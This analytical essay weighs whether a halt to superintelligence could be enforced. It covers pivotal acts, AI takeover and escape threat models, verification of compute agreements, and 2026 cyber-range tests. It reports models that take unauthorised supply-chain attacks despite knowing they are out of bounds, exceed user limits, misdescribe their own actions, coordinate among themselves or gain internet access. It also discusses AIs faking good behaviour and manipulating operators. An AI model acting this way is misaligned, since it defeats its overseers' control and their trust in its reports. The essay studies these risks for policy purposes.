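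McAleese (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* without relying on specific numbers. Delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. Otherwise, delay tends to increase the total risk, because superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases.

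In Bostrom's defence, governments rarely give much weight to people who might live centuries from now. But Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he adds moderate caution of this kind to a version with a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the best delay increases from nothing to 1.1 years, a much smaller change than the one that comes from changing whose lives count.

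A person persuaded by Bostrom's model could come to accept a long halt by giving weight to future generations. Someone who counted only the living might accept one after concluding that catastrophe was almost certain and safety research was making no progress. If the risk is 99 percent and never falls, the best choice even in Bostrom's basic model is never to launch.

A halt would also be easier to justify if ordinary medicine or narrow AI greatly reduced deaths from ageing, because people would lose less by waiting. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50 percent starting risk, a fall in mortality to the level he expects from superintelligence lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. A leader that wants a halt therefore has a good reason to keep developing narrow medical systems.

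### Officials and executives who reject slowing down

Bostrom is willing to accept a high risk for a very large benefit, but the best-known people in government and industry who oppose slowing down tend to doubt that the risk is high or to fear it less than losing to China.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, argued on X in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He wrote that the leading models had similar abilities and that no company's AI had improved itself out of its competitors' reach. The evidence since then is mixed. Fist and Khan report that Anthropic's results for its recent Mythos models suggest a faster trend, but that Epoch AI's broader measure showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

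Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that talk of doom was discouraging the investment that makes AI safer and more useful. Nvidia would lose a great deal of business in a halt, but his argument still deserves an answer. Like Clymer, Huang expects progress in capability to help with safety. But under Clymer's plan, the developer prepares for the danger and changes course when its AI becomes powerful enough, while Huang gives no point at which to stop.

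For others, the main drawback of delay is losing ground to rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg's call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". On this view, a lead is valuable because it lets a country win, so giving it up for a halt would defeat its purpose.

Fist and Khan are more moderate. They call slowing the frontier a "drastic step" because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. But they think it might be justified if automated AI research led to much faster progress and severe risks, and they want the government to work out in advance which activities would be too dangerous. They also doubt that slowing this research has to slow innovation overall, since companies could move staff and computing power to applying AI in other fields and defending against its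 misuse.

That is a good answer to the objection about lost benefits if the halt leaves existing models in use, as Plan A would. But the halt would still hold back benefits that only superintelligence could provide, such as the very long lives in Bostrom's model.

Sacks's argument would fail if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than its competitors could follow. Huang's would fail if more capable models became harder to control despite heavy investment in safety. To change their minds, people concerned mainly about China would have to believe that China would stop too, or that the US could win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built.

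## Whether an AI can be strong enough to enforce a halt and safe enough to use

Using an AI to enforce a halt risks losing control of it, as racing does. The AI has to be powerful enough to stop other developers, and it still has to do what its operators want.

Let N be the lowest level of AI capability needed to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and let S be the highest level at which people can still trust the system. The plan works only if N is no greater than S. Otherwise, any system strong enough to enforce a halt is too dangerous to use.

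S is assumed to be low because alignment is unsolved, but it isn't zero. People can use a weak system without having solved alignment, as long as it couldn't do much harm even if it tried. They disagree about whether a system that weak could stop the others.

S also depends on how much risk people will accept. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a system that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who thought humanity would probably survive without a pivotal act would demand much better odds, and so put S lower.

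A longer lead gives researchers more time to raise S. But N may rise too, since it depends on how strong the rivals are. A system that could overpower today's AI projects might fail against next year's, which will have better AI to defend them.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act exists

A weak pivotal act is something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop every other AI project, and that people could not already do without AI. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists. The people who run the other projects don't want to be stopped, and they are roughly as capable as the leader. If the leader needs an AI to stop them, its staff must have failed to find a way, so the AI has to be able to do things the staff can't. He sees no reason why such an AI would be harmless.

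*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* explains why we should trust an AI less as it becomes more capable. An AI whose goals don't include human welfare will usually have a reason to kill everyone if it finds an easy and reliable way to do so. A weak AI with such goals behaves well because it never finds one, but an AI capable of a pivotal act would probably find one.

The operators would then depend entirely on having designed the system correctly. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its safeguards keep working. Developers would have to train it on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a dangerous task it could never practise. Yudkowsky points out that they could not let it fail 1,000 times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Some faults, such as a tendency to fake good behaviour, may also appear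 only once a system is capable enough to fake it well.

The third condition is the weakest part of this argument. Governments could close the chip factories without AI if they agreed to. They haven't agreed, and an AI that helped them reach an agreement wouldn't have to overpower anybody. In 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope of such an agreement, and he warned that joint restraint by the powerful would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. MIRI now asks governments for roughly such a stop. If they can enforce it with inspectors and ordinary computers, N is close to zero.

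### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, and that stopping their development would take international coordination of a kind that has often failed. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because no single act has to remove the danger.

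In his view, aligned AI can reduce the risk by speeding up alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. It can also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. "Free energy" here presumably means easy opportunities, such as badly defended computers that a rogue system could take over.

If Christiano is right, there is no level of capability below which AI is useless. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent a year for five years. Humanity's chance of surviving the period is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If weak but trustworthy systems halve the yearly risk, the chance rises to 59 percent, and if they halve it again, to 77 percent. Together the two reductions more than double the chance of survival, though neither is pivotal.

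Christiano's approach works only if the dangerous period ends. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent a year, the chance of surviving twenty years falls to 36 percent. Yudkowsky expects the number of projects able to destroy the world to keep growing, which would raise the yearly risk. An alignment method that every developer adopts could end the danger. That would be a good outcome, but it is closer to using the lead for alignment than to using it for a halt.

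Christiano is also more hopeful about S. He expects AI to become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky imagines a leap from safe training to a dangerous task, but Christiano expects developers to train systems on small tasks with quick feedback and combine those skills in large projects, many of them staffed by people at first. People could check the results, since verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field. An engineer could inspect an AI's design for a device that disables chips without trusting the AI that produced it. However, nobody could check every step of an attack the AI was carrying out in real time.

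Christiano's objection to force raises N. A company strong enough to take away everyone's powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. An AI that enforced a halt would have to withstand that response as well as shut down rival projects.

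Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that stopping dangerous AI by force would take an extremely powerful AI, but they disagree about whether there is another way. Christiano considers it unlikely by historical standards that ordinary political influence would win the necessary restrictions, though he gives this a higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to survival.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* seeks a middle position by replacing the pivotal act with an "AI defense system" whose form it leaves open. The new name avoids some unproductive political arguments, but the system would still need aligned AI that is capable enough for the job, so the condition relating N and S still applies. The review also points out that "melt all GPUs" assumes an AI that is safe because it accepts correction. It favors an AI that has learned good values, which might be safe at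 a higher level of capability but might also refuse an order to enforce a halt.

### Leaving the enforcement to people

The most direct way to lower N is to have AI find violations and people deal with them. The narrow detector described earlier, which flags data centres for inspectors to visit, could do little harm if it misbehaved. The same would be true of a tool that checks whether a declared training run matches its records.

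This approach gives up the power to act without other countries' consent. If a country with nuclear weapons refuses to let inspectors in, a better detector won't help, and the other governments have to choose between bargaining, sanctions and force. The approach is also slower, because officials may argue for months over evidence that an AI produced in minutes.

Using AI for persuasion is riskier. An AI that can talk a reluctant government into a halt can probably also talk its operators into giving it more freedom. *AGI Ruin* counts an AI as dangerous once it can treat people as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way contact with them. Persuasion may therefore lower N and S together. The operators could restrict the AI to presenting evidence that outsiders can check. This would be safer, but the events of 2026 suggest that evidence alone may not be enough.

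### Confining the system to one domain

The other approach is to raise S by limiting what the system can do. A developer might try to build an AI that is superhuman at designing nanotechnology but no better than people at hacking or deception. Such an AI could be far more capable in its field than anyone would accept in a general agent.

Yudkowsky doubts that developers can separate abilities so neatly. He argues that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the same abilities let it drive both. In his view, the best methods for solving the problems people want solved will also solve problems they don't want solved. The example is a little unfair, since red and blue cars are far more alike than chemistry and hacking. But the abilities needed to stop a rival are much closer to the dangerous ones than chemistry is to hacking. An AI confined to cyber attacks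 would have exactly the skills it needed to escape its operators' computers.

Confinement also limits the range of tasks an AI can do, and enforcement seems to require a wide range. To halt AI worldwide, a system would have to find hidden projects, disable them, predict how their owners would respond, and stop the owners from rebuilding. A developer could divide this work among several narrow systems and have people coordinate them, but that would bring back the delays of human enforcement. The developer would also have to keep the systems from coordinating among themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

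### Capability: the cyber tests of 2026

The best public evidence about N comes from hacking tests, because breaking into rivals' computers is one way a leader might stop them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.5 was the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts.

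By December the models had solved a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median cost per success of $168 compared with $429.

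OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this means the model could, with the right tools and access, find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step. Both Astra models are general-purpose, which fits Yudkowsky's view that dangerous skills come with general ability, though it doesn't prove that a narrow system couldn't have the same skills.

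These results are relevant to N, but they don't show that any model has reached it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

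Disrupting one network in a test is very far from halting AI worldwide. Suppose a halt required an AI to disable 200 data centres, and it had a 99 percent chance of success at each. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of disabling all of them would be 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Even 12 successes in 12 test runs can't establish a 99 percent success rate, since they are statistically consistent with a true rate of about 78 percent. A flaw shared by every site would improve the AI's odds, but a single repair could then bring all the sites back. The owners would also have backups, spare equipment and governments to protect them, and the AI would have to keep them from recovering for the whole halt.

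The leader may not keep its hacking advantage for long, either. Haigh says AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by four to six months. He expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Defenders could use those models to find and fix their own weaknesses, which would raise N.

### Trust: whether the models stay within their limits

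To enforce a halt, an AI would have to attack only the targets it was given. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after finding that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable in describing what it had done.

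Part of the trouble was that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. This would be harder with an AI that enforced a halt, because its targets would deliberately obstruct it.

AISI found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulated security work, the model completed unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that others will install. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less. In some runs, it continued after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes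 it noted in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds, then took it anyway. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautioned that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

However, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic office work.

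Both sets of results could be right, since a model can become more reliable in ordinary work and less reliable when its task is to attack something. AISI's tests more closely resemble enforcing a halt. If an enforcement campaign took 50 independent operations and the AI exceeded its orders as often as Sol did in AISI's tests, the chance that it would stay within its orders throughout would be 0.937^50, or about 4 percent. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, the chance would be 3 percent after only ten operations. These tests may give a model more temptation to exceed its orders than real operations would, but a real rival might also set traps for it.

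The faults may be fixable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But its decision to sell the model for office and scientific work is weak evidence that anyone should trust it to attack other countries' data centres. The delay would also be more serious for a leader trying to enforce a halt. If the leader had a three-month lead, repairing a similar fault could use up more than half of that time, and the leader would be under pressure to use the system anyway.

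## How long a halt could hold

Even a leader that could safely stop its rivals would gain little if they soon started again. If alignment takes decades, as some people think it will, the halt would have to last for decades too. How long it lasts depends largely on how the leader brings it about.

If the leader simply stops, the halt lasts until someone else catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team, roughly estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the US and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the paper estimates that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

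If the leader stops its rivals by denying them chips, the halt lasts until they have made or smuggled enough. An agreed halt lasts as long as the parties can detect cheating and still want the agreement. Better algorithms shorten both kinds of halt because they reduce the number of chips a rival or cheater needs.

### The limit set by better algorithms

Suppose that training a dangerous system now takes T units of compute and that a hidden project can use only C. Each year, researchers find more efficient methods, and the requirement falls by a factor g. After t years it is T/gᵗ. The halt is safe until the requirement has fallen to C, which happens after

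t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

years. Scher and colleagues take g to be about 3, based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and others. That means developers have needed a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of capability.

| T/C | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
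| 1,000 | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 | 22.7 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

Only the column for g = 3 uses Ho's estimate, and the other rates are illustrations. The column for g = 6 also fits a project that doubles its compute every year while the requirement falls threefold, since the gap then closes by a factor of six each year. Such growth is more likely than a fixed stock when a leader denies chips to a rival that is building its own chip industry. A rival that starts with a tenth of the compute it needs will have enough in 2.1 years if it never obtains another chip, and in 1.3 years if it doubles its stock annually. A rate of 60 is extreme, but progress might speed up greatly if AI systems took over the research.

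As an example of a ratio of 100, suppose a project has 1,000 hidden H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Running at realistic efficiency, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If a dangerous system needed 3 × 10²⁷ operations, an invented figure, the project would be short by a factor of 100. At g = 3, it would have enough computing power after about four years.

Limits on chips lengthen a halt by reducing C, but the added time grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. Finding nine-tenths of a hidden stock of chips adds 2.1 years when g is 3 and 5.7 years when g is 1.5, so slowing research also makes the search for chips more worthwhile. For a halt to last 30 years with a ratio of 100, the compute requirement could fall by no more than about 14 percent a year. At g = 3, it falls by 67 percent a year.

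A ban on research would lower g because fewer people would be looking for better methods and those who found one could not publish it. A hidden project would have to make its own discoveries instead of reading about other people's. Limits on chips would also lower g, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

The formula assumes steady progress, so it tends to overstate how long a halt could hold. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump that size would shorten the 4.2-year halt to 2.4 years, perhaps with little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start. T is also unknown. If governments overestimate it tenfold, the halt would be another 2.1 years shorter at g = 3.

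Existing AI systems could also keep g high after people have stopped. If they can already do much of the work of AI research, a ban on training new models would leave them running in every data centre, able to continue that work. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early, before governments have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. They wrote in 2025 that models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much this way. That is harder to say now, given Amodei's account of how much AI contributed to building its successors by the summer of 2026.

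### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is meant to both raise T/C and lower g. The United States and China would sign it first and persuade other countries to join. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would make the main decisions. A technical body would track chips, monitor training and update the limits.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any training | 10²² operations | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
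| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training | 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Keeping chips together or networking them | The equivalent of 16 H100s | Owners put the chips in declared, monitored sites within 120 days |

The ban on large training runs would apply to work that companies already do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ by that year. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on the same scale. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

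The limit on chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of them would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The chip limit is less effective against retraining an existing model, where the legal limit is 10²³ operations, because the same chips would reach that in about ten weeks. Someone could download a model and retrain it past the legal limit without owning enough chips to need monitoring. The technical body could reduce the chip limit to eight, but retraining to the legal limit would still take only about five months.

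All these limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. If g stayed at 3, the largest safe unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so a single home computer would reach the limit after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

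They therefore propose to restrict research as well, though they call this "normally a bad idea". Their draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which nobody may do, publish, fund or teach. Research on narrow uses, such as diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted.

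If a country or company broke the rules, the others would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. In an emergency, or if nothing else worked, the draft would allow cyber attacks or limited military strikes on the facilities involved. This would apply to countries outside the agreement too.

The agreement would have no end date, and the parties would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

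Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would go without some useful AI, the US would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that an authoritarian government could misuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous and more likely to lead to authoritarian rule.

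### How the parties would check on each other

Inspectors would have to answer two questions: whether a country has declared all its chips, and what the declared chips are doing.

Large sites are the easiest to find. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal, and several organisations already track their construction from satellite images. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, these images provide an independent check on public listings, which vary in accuracy.

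Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding a site with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. By the earlier arithmetic, even 100 hidden chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, three times the draft's limit on training. The agreement's limits would therefore be well below the scale that governments could be confident of detecting from outside.

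Power use is another clue, though it may become less reliable. Scher and Thiergart calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state could perhaps power a secret site without using the public grid. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. After five years at that rate, the same computing would need only about 12 megawatts. There were around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate, so a secret project might then look like any of several hundred ordinary sites. This is one reason the draft would ban research on more efficient chips.

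A data centre built underground would be harder to find, since methods that detect buried construction may not show whether it is a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that remote surveillance is of limited use against deliberate concealment and cannot easily detect violations in software. Inspections give more reassurance, but a country has to allow them.

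In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check a data centre's plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. Suppliers of specialised parts could also report where they sent them. But developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which makes searches for large hidden clusters less useful. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip to remain effective even then.

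At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish running an existing model from training a new one. Training with current methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slower cables could prevent training while leaving the chips able to answer users' questions. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Larsen reports that some work has begun on refitting data centres so that they can only run models, but that much remains to be done.

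Monitoring mechanisms built into the chips might eventually track what they are used for. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable government, and longer to install them. Until then, they would want inspectors on site or the chips switched off, so a halt agreed in a hurry would begin with the least convenient methods.

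The draft also allows "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection unanimously, and the US and China both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. That makes the agreement's strongest tool least effective against the two countries most able to cheat, although a veto would look suspicious and both countries would still have their spies and satellites.

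### How long a secret project could stay hidden

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many years a secret project could last. The AI Futures Project has modelled such projects for Plan A, but *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions and that they remain substantially uncertain.

The number of people involved probably matters as much as the number of chips. Suppose each member of a secret team has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing it. A team of 200, about as many authors as the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists, would have a 13 percent chance of staying secret for one year and almost no chance of lasting four. A team of 20 would have an 82 percent chance of lasting one year and a 45 percent chance of lasting four, roughly the time it would need in the earlier example with a ratio of 100.

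A government could improve these odds by choosing loyal staff and isolating them on a military base. The draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers and their families is meant to worsen those odds. Larsen is also enthusiastic about lie detectors and ways to audit AI work without revealing private data, as long as no single party controls the technology.

Researchers would be easier to watch if there were few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs, and place auditors in organisations likely to employ them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre similarly kept former weapons scientists in peaceful work. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting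 much attention, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

Governments can also prepare to cheat before an agreement exists. Scher and colleagues doubted in 2025 that any state had a large secret AI facility, but thought this might change as governments came to understand what superintelligence would mean. The total number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the world's supply. A government that hid 10,000 chips before signing would still have them, no matter how carefully inspectors tracked new ones.

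### How halts end

A halt can also end because governments no longer want it. Friedman reported that Plan A's designers see a roughly 48 percent chance that their deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the deal would have about a 14 percent chance of lasting 30 years intact. MIRI's agreement might be more or less stable, but it too would have to survive seven or eight American presidential elections to last that long.

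Treaties with no end date often end. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, and the US left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Even so, the treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons counts as a success, but a halt on superintelligence could fail completely if a single country broke it.

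Suspicion alone could end a halt. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders weighing the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They might choose to race even if no secret project existed. Verification therefore has to reassure countries that others are complying, as well as detect violations.

A successful halt may also weaken its own support. If no disaster happens for ten years, voters and officials may conclude that the danger was exaggerated, while the benefits they are giving up by going without better AI will still be obvious.

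MIRI's draft makes it hard for governments to relax or tighten the limits, because the US and China both have to agree. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Better algorithms would require lower limits year after year, so either country could weaken the halt considerably by refusing to update it, without cheating or withdrawing.

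A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government determined to race would seem to have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the US and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. These would make leaving much less attractive, but would also make countries more afraid to sign.

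### New chipmakers and a fast restart

Monitoring chips is feasible partly because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues think it would be hard to copy this supply chain in secret, though they point out that China already produces some notable AI chips.

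Under an agreement, inspectors would monitor Chinese chip factories along with the others. If the US instead imposed a halt by denying chips to China, it would not control those factories, and the halt would last only until they could make enough chips. New chipmakers therefore threaten an imposed halt much more than an agreed one.

An agreed halt still has to deal with countries that join to build up an industry and then leave. The draft would generally let members buy chips from each other, but would require the Executive Council's unanimous approval for sales of chipmaking equipment. Chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer.

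Kokotajlo's worry about a faster race after Plan A applies to any halt during which the parties keep making chips. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows tenfold during a ten-year halt and algorithms become 20 percent more efficient each year. Developers would end the decade with about 62 times as much effective compute. A training run that would have needed all the world's chips for a year at the start would take about six days at the end. If the stock had not grown, the same run would take about two months.

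MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production, so that companies could replace old chips and expand modestly but not build up a large stock. Plan A instead includes plans to destroy the newer data centres. A cap is less dramatic and doesn't depend on anyone carrying out a threat during a crisis, but it would leave all the chips that existed when the halt began, which were already enough for a dangerous race.

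### Whether to destroy the chips

Some critics of Plan A would rather destroy the chip industry, arguing that it would take a long time to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept this argument. If the chips were left in place, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before the others could intervene.

They decided against destroying the chip industry because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use well enough, and because destroying it would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI. The most advanced factories also make processors for phones, so closing them would affect much more than AI. A milder option would be to ban making new AI chips but let the factories make other kinds.

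The AI Futures Project's worry about hidden chips still applies, since destroying the declared chips would make the hidden ones more valuable. If a secret project also improved its algorithms while no one else did, it might be years ahead by the time anyone discovered it.

But a hidden stock of chips would shrink if nobody could replace broken ones. Suppose a fifth of the chips failed each year. At g = 3, the safe period with a ratio of 100 would increase only from 4.2 to 5.3 years. But if a research ban had lowered g to 1.2, the project's compute would shrink faster than the requirement, so it would never catch up. The failure rate is a guess, and a careful project could preserve chips by leaving them switched off until it needed them. Still, closing the factories and stopping the research would work much better together than either would alone.

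A ban on all large AI data centres would also simplify inspections, because inspectors who found one would not have to work out whether it was training a new model or running an old one.

Destruction is therefore a good defence against a country that openly restarts, but a less certain one against a country that cheats in secret. Its greatest disadvantage is political, because governments would have to give up an industry worth trillions of dollars, and services that hundreds of millions of people use, before the danger was beyond dispute. Fewer governments will agree to a halt that would be very hard to reverse, even though such a halt may last longer.

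## Whether leading developers give up their lead and whether rivals follow

No government has yet ordered the leading developers to stop building more capable AI, so they hold back only when they choose to. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised in writing to hold back under certain conditions. In 2026 each paused or delayed some of its work, even though Anthropic had weakened its promise early in the year.

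### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of a race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions.

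If every rival kept a promise like OpenAI's to stop competing with a careful leader and help it instead, the leader could slow down as much as it liked. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to finishing first, and it has never stopped competing under this promise. Its views also seem to have changed. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company wants many firms to succeed rather than just one, which is hard to reconcile with helping a competitor finish first.

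In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stronger safeguards to its own models as they became more dangerous, and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had also promised to define its fourth level of risk, including tests for warning signs, before it trained models at the third level. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but hadn't published those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that it did have capability thresholds for the fourth level.

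Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, changed the central promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a good reason for this, since a company with no lead would barely delay dangerous AI by stopping alone. But the company judges the size of its own lead, and US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so it could nearly always decide that its lead was too small. The change also gives rivals less reason to stop, because they can't count on Anthropic to stop if it is level with them or behind.

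### The pauses and delays of 2026

| When | Developer | What it held back | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Public release of a Mythos model | Safeguards against hacking weren't ready |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | Tighter security and monitoring |
| Around August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models |
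| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and much other work with its most capable models | A model had gained internet access |
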